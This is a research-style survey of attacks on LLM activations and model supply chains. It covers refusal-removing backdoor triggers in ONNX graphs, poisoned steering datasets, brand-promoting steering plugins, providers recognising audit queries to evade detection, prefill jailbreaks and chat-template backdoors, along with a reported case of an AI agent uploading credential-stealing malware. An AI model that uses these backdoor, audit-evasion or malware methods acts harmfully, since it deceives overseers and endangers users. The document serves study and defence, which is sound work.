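In several designs, the user has an easier option than tampering with activations. When the user's device picks the next token, as in Petals and Cunningham's system, the user can feed back any token as though the model had chosen it. They could start the reply with a sentence agreeing to a harmful request and let the model continue, which can weaken a refusal without editing any vectors. Fan and Wang's version doesn't allow this as directly, because the server picks the tokens. It is also the version meant for companies that keep most of their weights secret, so the user can't run the model at home. These two limits give users of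 this version the most reason to tamper with activations.

A provider that receives activations instead of text can't screen the prompt, and it can screen the answer only if it picks the output tokens. It could instead look for unusual activations, as Yousefi and Debroy do with images. Their experiment is close to this case because the altered values enter on the device's side of the split.

The provider could also use prompt reconstruction to detect tampering. Fan and Wang cite a proof that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states. A provider could search for the prompt behind a message, run it through the first layers and compare the result with the activations it received. If no prompt produced a close match, the user had probably altered the activations. But Fan and Wang's search takes 2,000 steps per prompt, which would be a lot of computation for every request,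 and reconstructing every prompt would remove the privacy that the split was supposed to offer.

As with other forms of misuse, the likely victims are people outside the system. A user's altered activations affect that user's own conversation, but they could harm other customers if malformed data crashed a shared server. vLLM's documentation describes the same danger for embeddings.

### How widely is split inference used?

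Large models are routinely split across machines. Borzunov and colleagues note that models with more than 50 billion parameters need several high-end graphics processors, or several servers, just to run. One operator usually owns all of these machines and could tamper with the model in simpler ways than altering its activations.

There is less evidence that models are split between parties who don't trust each other. Petals is the clearest working example. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues reported that volunteers kept it running continuously, outside the team's own experiments. Qu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several companies were building platforms for shared inference, which suggests commercial interest but doesn't show how many people use them. For models split between a device and the cloud, Li, Liu and colleagues tested a prototype under controlled network conditions. Cunningham's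 system ran over real connections to rented machines, but only as an experiment.

Network delay is one reason to expect slow adoption. Each new token has to cross the network and back before the next one can start, unless the system guesses upcoming tokens in advance. Petals is mainly useful to people who want to run a model too big for their own hardware. Borzunov and colleagues found it about ten times faster than the usual alternative of repeatedly loading pieces of the model from ordinary memory into one graphics card.

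Some networks of volunteer machines avoid splitting for this reason. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes BeeNet, a live service that pays people for the use of their graphics cards. All 32 requests that Lin and Zhang sent it succeeded, but every reply carried the same hardware label, so the test couldn't show whether independent owners were doing the work. The open market they propose would begin with models that fit on a single consumer card. They worry most that a worker will pass off a smaller model as the one the customer paid for. Because the worker receives the prompt as text and writes the whole reply, it could also mislead the customer without altering any activations.

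## Can a provider or a serving plugin alter activations?

An inference provider can alter activations at any time because it runs the software that computes them. It rarely needs to, since it can also change the prompt, the weights or the answer. A serving plugin, which is an add-on to the software that runs a model, often has the same access to hidden states. Its author may be someone neither the provider nor the user knows.

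### What a provider would gain

A provider that wants its model to favour a certain brand could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, fine-tune the weights, or run a second program that rewrites the answers. A steering vector might have much the same effect but would leave less evidence, because it changes neither the text that reaches the model nor the model file. A hidden instruction shows up in any log of that text, and fine-tuning changes the file so that it no longer matches its original hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents.

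Steering also takes little compute. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding one vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, while the rest of the model needs roughly 16 billion operations, so replies wouldn't noticeably slow down. The provider could steer some requests and not others without loading a second model. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that a server can switch on for individual requests, are nearly as convenient.

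A dishonest company has little reason to tamper with activations when it can write a hidden instruction in a minute. An ordinary customer sees only the text they send and receive, not the provider's logs or model files, so a hidden instruction is as invisible to them as a steering vector. The steering vector leaves less evidence, but that only helps the company if someone is looking for it.

An employee acting alone, or an intruder on an honest company's servers, has a better reason to alter activations. If the company logs prompts and regularly checks the hash of its model file, altered activations could get past both checks. The attacker would still have to change the serving code or its settings, so the company should check those too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who may control all of a cloud provider's software outside a piece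 of protected hardware, and proposes using that hardware to recompute a sample of the activations.

### Do providers serve the model they advertise?

Several audits have tested whether customers get the model they pay for. None measured activations, but they give some idea of how far providers depart from what they advertise.

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers one particular model. Meta publishes the Llama weights, so the researchers could run the original models and compare them with the endpoints. They sent both the same prompts, such as a request to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers per prompt.

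Models usually choose words partly at random, so even two honest copies give different answers. The test therefore compares whole collections of answers, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here *p* and *p′* are two reference answers to a prompt, *q* and *q′* are two of the endpoint's answers to it, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. 𝔼 is the average over many pairs. If the same model produced both sets of answers, characters match about as often between the sets as within each one, so the result is close to zero.

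Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while four of the nine companies had no failures. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a 16-bit version, so rounding to 16 bits doesn't explain the failures.

The audit couldn't identify what caused the differences. A provider may have stored the weights with fewer bits to save money (quantisation), added a watermark to the text, set the word-selection rule incorrectly, or served a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The results are consistent with providers serving something other than the advertised model (substitution), but they are not evidence that anyone altered activations.

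Newer audits have found similar problems. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Each model gives some answers more often than others, so the distribution of its replies works as a fingerprint. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers selling the same model, and in 10 pairs the answers differed as much as answers from different models.

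Customers of closed models can also be unsure which model is answering, because many buy access through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model answered but doesn't prove it.

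In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A reseller that forwards requests to OpenAI or Anthropic handles only text, so it cannot access the activations of the model it resells. To tamper with activations, it would have to secretly run an open model instead, and the customer would then already be getting the wrong model.

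The motive differs too, because serving a cheaper model saves money on every request and altering activations does not. A provider that cuts costs dishonestly might have no interest in steering what its customers read.

### How a provider can pass the tests

In all these tests, the auditor sees the model's text but not the provider's hardware or software. The tests could still catch some tampering with activations, because a change strong enough to matter usually changes the answers. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text. A steering vector applied to every request might be detectable in a similar way.

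A provider that tampers only occasionally, or only on certain topics, is much harder to catch, as is a selective worker in a volunteer network. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies the equivalent problem for substitution, in which a provider sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If that share were 1%, an audit of 250 answers would contain only two or three from the cheaper model.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs a local copy of the model and checks whether the words the provider returns rank as high or as low in the local copy's probabilities as they should. The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. It also can't detect tampering that the provider switches off during the audit.

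To switch it off, the provider has to recognise the auditor's requests. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, explain why this can be easy. Auditors want to use few queries, so they choose inputs whose answers are especially likely to change if someone has modified the model. A provider can exploit this by running each query through both the original and the modified model and treating any disagreement as a sign of an audit. If answers change on a fraction $s_F$ of test inputs and $s_G$ of ordinary ones, the provider's average accuracy on the two groups is

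$$\frac{s_F + (1 - s_G)}{2} = \frac{1 + (s_F - s_G)}{2}$$

Test inputs are easier to recognise the more sensitive they are compared with ordinary inputs. For the most sensitive of five published methods, the difference was 0.423, which allows them to be recognised with about 71% accuracy. Detectors that Hoque and colleagues trained for each method did much better, scoring at least 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

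Their experiments covered only image classifiers. A provider might struggle to single out Bruckner's one-word questions because they look ordinary, although a hundred requests for random numbers from one account could look odd. Recognising audits would be especially useful to a provider that alters activations, because it can simply stop altering them during the tests, whereas a provider that substitutes a cheaper model has to keep the real one available to answer them.

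A provider can also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned small models to pass as large ones in three kinds of test. On LLMmap, which identifies models from their replies to a few specially written questions, the imitations passed 76% to 95% of the time, up from 4% to 12% before fine-tuning. They passed Gao and colleagues' test only 23% to 60% of the time, compared with 7% to 43% before fine-tuning and at least 97% for the genuine large models.

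An audit that compares many answers to varied prompts therefore seems harder to fool than one that asks a few known questions. Repeating the audit also matters. When Wu and colleagues retested their resellers 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 reseller-model combinations had switched between matching the official answers and differing from them.

### Which software gives access to activations?

Developers change activations for legitimate reasons, such as studying how a model works or adjusting its tone without retraining it. They usually do this with a hook, which is code that runs at a chosen layer and can read or replace the hidden states there. *Activation Surgery* notes that engineers also use hooks to measure delays and to write their own rules for choosing words.

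*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits eight open-source tools for steering models. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list several of the same tools and a commercial service when they describe how people already share steering vectors.

| Software | What it allows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's embedding option | Sending input vectors in place of text | Customers of a server whose operator has switched it on |
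| vLLM-Lens, released through a UK government code account | Reading hidden states and adding steering vectors in vLLM | Operators who install it |
| llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers | Adding a steering vector from a file | Whoever starts the program |
| repeng, steering-vectors, pyreft | Making and applying steering vectors or similar changes | Developers running the model in their own code |
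| Goodfire's Ember | Adjusting concepts inside hosted Llama models | Paying customers |

Most of these tools give access to activations only to people who already run the model. The exceptions are Ember, a paid steering service, and vLLM's embedding option, which covers only the vectors entering the first layer.

The larger risk comes from files that operators download and load themselves, because they may install a plugin from someone they would never give access to the server. Yan and colleagues found that all eight tools let a loaded plugin read and write hidden states at any layer, with no limit on the size of the change. None checked a digital signature or hash to confirm who made the file or whether someone had altered it. Four could run code in the file while loading it.

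### A security flaw in the embedding option

The embedding option has also had a serious conventional software flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 loaded customers' embeddings without checking them properly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* record traces the problem to a change in PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to handle arrays of numbers. PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking one kind of compressed array by default, so a malformed array could make the server write outside the memory set aside for that array. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run their own code on it.

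OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, based on an attacker with a basic account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* page, however, says anyone who can reach the server can exploit the flaw without logging in. The two pages may be describing different server set-ups.

This attack uses the embedding interface to break into the machine, not to steer the model. An intruder who gets code running there may be able to read other customers' prompts and rewrite the answers they receive. An ordinary software update fixed the vulnerability, but it doesn't restrict which correctly formatted vectors customers can send.

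### A steering plugin with a hidden purpose

Yan and colleagues also built a malicious plugin to show what the missing checks could allow. Its stated purpose is to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, which it does, but it also makes the model promote a chosen brand whenever a user asks for shopping advice.

A single steering vector would struggle to do both. When the researchers used only a vector promoting Coca-Cola on Llama-3.2-3B, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 74% to 28%, which anyone testing the plugin's advertised purpose would notice. Their solution was to use two vectors and a switch:

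$$h' = h + \alpha\left[g\,v_{\text{brand}} + (1-g)\,v_{\text{refuse}}\right]$$

The number α sets the strength of the change, and *g* is either 1 or 0. The plugin sets *g* by applying a small linear function to the hidden state of the last token. If the norm of the output exceeds a threshold, *g* is 1 and the plugin adds the brand vector. Otherwise *g* is 0 and it adds the refusal vector. The refusal vector is an ordinary steering vector made from harmful and harmless prompts. The attacker obtains the brand vector by optimisation, rewarding mentions of the brand and positive language about it while penalising mentions of a competitor.

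The tests covered six brands on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the model named the brand when answering a neutral consumer question. This happened in 62% to 100% of answers with the plugin and 4% to 60% without it. The range without the plugin is wide because the models often mention famous brands anyway, so the effect is clearest for brands they seldom mention. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers naming Mercedes rose from 8.9% to 95.6%. Across all the tests, 72% to 96% of the answers that named the brand were positive about it.

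The plugin's refusal feature also worked, with all five models refusing at least 96% of harmful requests. Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 16% to 100%. Someone comparing safety plugins might well choose this one for its results. But Yan and colleagues measured refusals only on safety-related questions, and the plugin adds its refusal vector to every request it doesn't recognise as being about shopping. If that made the model refuse ordinary questions, users would quickly complain.

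The plugin needs code as well as vectors, to compute *g* for each request. Yan and colleagues install this code when the program loads the file, so the full attack presumably works only in tools that allow this. But a file that can run code when loaded can also steal passwords or take over the computer, which is far worse. This is another case of Chen's airtight hatchway, in which the attacker already has more access than they need. Hidden advertising would still suit an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed for months, but stopping plugin files from running code is more urgent.

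Yan and colleagues report that a filter that checks for abnormal changes to hidden states reduced the attack's success by 80%, but they give few details of how they tested it.

### A steering dataset with a hidden effect

Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack needs no code. It targets people who make their own steering vectors from example texts that others have published. A dataset might contain 20 prompts with an instruction to answer in Spanish and the same 20 prompts without it. A steering vector made from the two sets should make the model answer in Spanish.

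The attacker changes a few words in the examples so that the steering vector made from them also suppresses refusals. For each word, the attacker considers replacements with the closest input vectors, many of which are near-synonyms, such as "describe" for "write" or "message" for "letter". A search then keeps the swaps that turn the steering vector furthest towards the anti-refusal direction, which the attacker finds by contrasting harmless prompts with harmful ones. The attack changed about 120 words across the 40 texts, or 4% to 6% of the words.

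The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text. Poisoning raised the vectors' cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The poisoned vectors made the models answer 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors, the models answered less than 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and vector, and 25% in the other. The largest increase was for lowercase text on Llama, from 4% to 55%.

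Ordinary checks don't reveal the problem. A user who recomputes the vector from the texts will find that it matches the published one, because the altered texts do produce that vector. Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a safety auditor, flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. On harmless prompts, the vectors mostly worked as well as clean ones, so a user who tested only the advertised feature would be satisfied.

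There is a simple defence. The user can calculate the anti-refusal direction on their own copy of the model and remove that component from any vector they make or download:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here *v* is the steering vector and $\hat{r}$ is the anti-refusal direction scaled to length 1. The defence removed an average of 82% of the attack's effect, with little change to the advertised feature. An attacker who anticipates the defence can keep the alignment between *v* and $\hat{r}$ low from the start, but the attack then has little effect. With the cosine between them capped at 0.10, the attack on the lowercase vector kept only 3% of its effect.

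This defence covers only attacks on refusals. It wouldn't remove a vector that promotes a brand, unless that vector pointed in a similar direction. A more general precaution is to test the steered model on requests unrelated to the vector's purpose, including harmful ones. A jump from 4% to 55% would be obvious in a test with 100 harmful prompts.

The harm depends on how the victim uses the model. Someone who runs it privately and never asks for anything harmful may notice no difference. A company that adds the vector to a public chatbot would unknowingly remove some of the chatbot's safeguards, and anyone could then exploit this, including people who had no part in the attack.

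### Vectors from retrieval and image systems

In some systems, the model receives vectors that another party computed, as in Fort's retrieval and image examples. But many retrieval systems use vectors only to find relevant documents, then give the model the documents' text. Someone who tampers with the stored vectors in these systems can change which documents the model reads, but cannot set its hidden states directly.

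If a system inserts vectors directly, whoever supplies them could make the model output prepared text, as in the compression experiments, but would need a copy of the model to compute the vectors. A document's supplier could more easily write instructions to the model in the document itself. The main advantage of tampering with the vector is that a filter for suspicious text has no text to examine.

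With images, the risk arises mainly if the operator pays another company to convert them into vectors and accepts those vectors through an interface like vLLM's. That company would then control part of the model's input in a form that people can't read. An operator can avoid this by accepting only text and images from outside and computing the vectors itself.

### Known incidents

The known incidents closest to activation tampering involve altered text. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in real-world use. Routers are services that pass requests between programming assistants and model providers. Some of the malicious ones could steal secrets or alter tool calls, the structured commands a model outputs for a program to carry out. An attacker who controls a router can replace a command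 with the exact one they want, which is simpler and more reliable than steering the model towards it.

Such behaviour may not be common. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses from their 20 resellers and found no confirmed cases of injected content. Four resellers returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, though none did so in the second round of tests. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, which could mean hidden text in the prompt or just overbilling. The tests used harmless, one-off requests, so they could have missed an attack triggered only by a password or a long conversation.

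As of 24 November 2025, MITRE's record listed no known exploitation of the vLLM flaw. OSV had published the flaw only three days earlier, so the record is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited it later.

The steering attacks remain laboratory demonstrations. Yan and colleagues wrote their own malicious plugin, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues poisoned their own datasets. The audit of eight tools looked for missing safeguards, so it can't show whether malicious plugins are in circulation. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that far fewer people share steering vectors than share whole models, so an attacker would probably reach more victims by publishing a malicious model file.

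## Can a downloaded model file alter its own activations?

A downloaded model can alter its own activations if the download includes instructions for the computation as well as weights, as many downloads do. Whoever wrote those instructions can add a step that changes the hidden states when a certain word appears in the prompt. Researchers have built several models that do this, but the malicious uploads that scans have confirmed so far contained ordinary malware or altered text.

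### What comes with the weights

Weights are numbers, and a program also needs instructions for which operations to apply to them. For common designs, a short configuration file is enough because the program already has code for the layers. A model with a new kind of attention usually has to come with Python code that defines that attention, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms.

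Transformers, a widely used library for running models, runs code bundled with a model only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same rights as any other program the user runs. Users routinely turn this option on. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision requires it.

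Some file formats also allow code to run while the file loads. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, warns that pickle, a Python format for saving objects, is one of these formats. This code could attach a hook to the model, as a steering plugin does, or change the library that computes the layers.

Other formats, such as ONNX, store the computation as a graph of operations and the connections between them. The program that runs the model follows this graph, so any operation that someone adds becomes part of the model. Many downloads also include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the model's input text. A template can add hidden instructions to that text, but it affects activations only by changing the tokens the model reads.

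An attacker can change any of these parts without changing the original weights, so a check that covers only the weights will pass. A hash of the whole download would reveal the change, but the user needs a trusted hash of that exact version to compare it with, and often there isn't one. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) notes that model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that most people run.

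### The two parts of an architectural backdoor

In Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, an architectural backdoor has a trigger detector, which looks for the attacker's signal, and a second component that changes the computation when the signal is present. Briglia and colleagues use a simple version:

$$h' = h + s\,T(x)$$

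Here *s* is a steering vector, and *T(x)* is 1 if the trigger appears in the input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Without the trigger, the model adds zero and behaves like the original.

A plain "if" statement could do the detecting, but a reviewer might notice it. Briglia and colleagues use arithmetic that looks like part of a neural network:

$$T(x) = \max\, \sigma\left(100\,(0.5 - |z - \tau|)\right)$$

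In this formula, *z* is a token's number in the vocabulary, τ is the trigger's number, and the maximum runs over all tokens in the input. The sigmoid function σ is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative numbers. A matching token gives σ(50), or about 1. Any other token's number differs from τ by at least 1, so it gives at most σ(−50), or about 0.

### A hidden switch for refusals

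In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) inserted a refusal-removing vector into the ONNX graphs of two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They made the vector from the models' hidden states on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, using the layer where the two sets were furthest apart. The altered graph applies the vector at each layer's normalisation steps when the prompt begins with the word "ShadowLogic".

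The trigger appears only in the prompt, but the model generates its answer over many later passes. So when the graph detects the trigger, it writes a marker into the KV cache, then checks for that marker in every later pass. It also replaces the trigger with blank space before the model processes the prompt.

With the trigger, the attack succeeded on 62% of AdvBench's harmful prompts for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama, compared with 0% for the unmodified models. Answers took about 1.2% longer to generate.

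Someone who wants an unrestricted model for their own use doesn't need a hidden switch. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the platform had more than 6,500 models openly tagged as uncensored or similar in July 2026. The switch is more useful against someone else's service. If a company built a public chatbot on the altered file, the model would refuse requests as normal in the company's tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could get around the refusals.

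### Reaching other users in the same batch

Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. The requests go through the same graph but shouldn't affect one another. Küchler and colleagues' backdoor, from May 2025, lets one request affect others in the same batch. The attacker publishes an altered model, waits for a company to deploy it, and then sends the company's server a request that starts with a trigger such as "@@get".

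The detector adds up some of the first-layer keys in the KV cache and compares the total with the value that the trigger produces. Because these keys stay in the cache, the backdoor remains active for the whole answer. Two of its three attacks copy values between positions in the batch, so they work whenever the trigger fires. The "set" attack sends the attacker's output to the victim, and the "get" attack sends the victim's output to the attacker.

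A "steer" attack changes how the model processes the victim's request, and its success is less certain. The researchers prepared it by fine-tuning one or two layers on 100 texts paired with the response they wanted. They stored the resulting change in the weights and applied it only when the trigger was present. The table gives the success rate at the best layers for each model, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

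| What the attacker wants the model to do | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt in its answer | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse the request | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Say it has to report the user to a security team | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Success depends heavily on the choice of layer. On Gemma, the threat to report the user appeared in only 3% of answers at some layers. But an attacker can test every layer before publishing the model, so the highest success rates are the relevant ones. A "get" attack copies only the answer, so a thief who makes the model repeat the prompt in its answer obtains both.

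This attack harms strangers, and the attacker needs no server access beyond an ordinary account. But they must persuade a company to deploy their file, and they can't choose whose requests share a batch with theirs. Küchler and colleagues therefore consider the attack better suited to indiscriminate eavesdropping or phishing than to targeting a particular person. They expect the main danger to come from third parties who convert or fine-tune models and republish them.

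### Models that process images

In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues tested their backdoor on two models that answer questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They made a refusal vector from 32 pairs of prompts, each shown with a plain black image so that the hidden states would resemble those in normal use. When a harmless question contained the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused every time and LLaVA refused at least 98.7% of the time. A different vector made both models describe harmful images as harmless in every test, and another made them identify other makes of car as BMWs almost every time. Without the trigger, the models were as accurate as before.

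The triggers in these tests were ordinary words, "image" and "car", so users would set off the backdoor themselves without the attacker sending anything. But a buyer would probably notice in early testing that a model refused every question containing "image", so a real attacker would need a rarer trigger. For image generators, the researchers used the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin one. When ordinary captions contained that letter, the share of FLUX-1 pictures that an automated checker judged to contain nudity rose from 0.8% to 90.5%.

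### Can retraining remove the backdoor?

Retraining changes a model's weights but leaves its operations in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor built into the architecture still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

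Backdoors that steer language models may be less durable. Briglia and colleagues' detector compares token IDs, which fine-tuning doesn't normally change, but their steering vector works only while its direction keeps roughly the same meaning in the model's hidden states. Light fine-tuning would probably preserve that meaning, but training from scratch would not. Küchler and colleagues' detector relies on first-layer keys, so retraining the weights that produce those keys could disable the trigger. Schulz and colleagues expect their backdoor to survive fine-tuning but didn't test it.

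### An easier attack through the template

Fogel and colleagues achieved similar effects by adding fewer than ten lines to a chat template. When the user's message contained "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Another template made the models include a link of the attacker's choice in about 90% of answers. The template is simpler than a fixed steering vector, and more precise, because it would be hard to make a fixed vector produce an exact web address.

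### What have scans of public models found?

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the largest figures. By April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures greatly overstate the number of attacks because the scanner flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose. The scanner also looks for architectural backdoors and flagged an ONNX file called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues treat such files only as suspicious because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the supposed backdoors.

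In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 models from three platforms and recorded the requests each one made to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. These typically opened a command shell or connected to an outside computer. One gave its author remote control of the victim's machine and had 108 downloads in three days. The model described on its page needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB.

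Four scanners that inspect files without running them caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. In a sample of 10,000 models, they flagged 565, but only eight of those were malicious.

None of this is strong evidence of how common activation tampering is. Ali and Case's tool detects harmful requests to the operating system, but a model can add a vector to its hidden states without making such requests. Their automatically generated test inputs would also be unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

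Attackers have used altered templates in practice. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. One attacker hid a Windows program after the weights and changed the template so that the model would ask users to run the command that unpacked it. Another attacker used a template that, when given a trigger phrase, told coding agents to download and run a script. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Hugging Face has since disabled all five models.

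The same month, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had uploaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file directed the Transformers library to Python code that stole passwords and keys before any weights loaded. The agent's next upload contained no weights.

As with steering plugins, an attacker who can run code on a victim's computer has little need to alter activations. But an ONNX graph normally contains only mathematical operations and can't open a command shell, so changing the model's computation may be the most a malicious author can do. Architectural backdoors therefore make the most sense in this format, though none has been confirmed outside research.

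### Which defences work?

The simplest precaution is to use a weight-only format, such as safetensors or GGUF, and leave trust_remote_code off. The user's software then supplies the layers, so the download can't contain an architectural backdoor. Safetensors also rejects files with extra data after the weights, which would have blocked the hidden Windows program. However, users can't run a new design until their software supports it, and they remain exposed if they install the altered code separately, for example as a "faster" version of a model's software.

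Reading a model's code does not reliably reveal a backdoor. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored versions. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. The practitioners had little time, but only four files to read.

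Comparing a file with a trusted original is easier. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph, publishing the hashes of trusted versions, and comparing graphs automatically before deployment. Legitimate optimisation also changes a graph, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A company can avoid this problem by making its own ONNX file from the official weights.

The same comparison works for templates, but Fogel and colleagues warn that many organisations customise theirs for good reasons. They counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so the platform could plausibly review every template.

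Küchler and colleagues built a checker for models that process several users' inputs in one batch. It labels each value in the model's graph with the user whose input it depends on, and the model fails if one user's output carries another user's label. Of 1,680 ONNX files, the checker proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269, and reached no verdict on the other 1,050. The leaks were accidental and came from an operation that compresses numbers using the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a company has to check every size it uses. The checker also wouldn't detect ShadowLogic, because it affects only the request that contains the trigger.

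A server can also look for unusual activations while the model runs. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on how much hidden states normally change from one layer to the next. It caught all the triggered requests to Qwen3-VL and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal ones. On BLIP, an image-search model, it caught 92.4% but wrongly flagged almost 10%, which would mean many false alarms on a busy service. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make detection harder by spreading a smaller change over several layers.

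GGUF files generally circulate without digital signatures. A signature would let users detect a copy of a well-known model that someone else had altered, but it wouldn't help if the publisher was malicious or if an attacker had stolen the publisher's signing key.

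## Can one user corrupt another's cached state through software?

An ordinary user can sometimes corrupt another user's cached state, even if nobody has tampered with the server's model or software. They can send text that makes the server store misleading keys and values in its KV cache, though they can't write to the cache directly. The server may then reuse those keys and values in someone else's conversation. Researchers have demonstrated two ways of doing this in the laboratory, and both exploit how servers store and share the cache.

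### How servers store and share the cache

A server can't know in advance how long each conversation will become, so vLLM divides the cache into blocks of a fixed size, normally 16 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, one block takes 16 × 128 KiB, or 2 MiB. The blocks of one request can be scattered around memory, and the server finds them with a block table. As Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) explain in *BlockJack*, each active request has one row in this table, and each entry in the row gives the number of a memory block. For the token at position *p*, counting from zero, the server looks up

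$$\text{entry} = \lfloor p/16 \rfloor, \qquad \text{place in block} = p \bmod 16$$

so token 37 is at place 5 in the block listed in entry 2. Users have no command for editing the table, although Wang and colleagues show that a hardware fault can change it.

Two rows can list the same block, which lets requests share stored text. Many conversations with a chatbot begin with the same system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before the user's first message. With prefix caching, the server computes the keys and values for that opening once and reuses them. To recognise an opening it has already processed, vLLM gives each full block a hash:

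$$H_i = \mathrm{hash}(H_{i-1}, t_i, e_i)$$

$H_{i-1}$ is the previous block's hash, $t_i$ is the list of tokens in the block, and $e_i$ covers anything else that must match, such as an image. Two blocks should therefore match only if everything before them matches too. This sharing is safe in principle because the same opening produces the same keys and values no matter who sends it.

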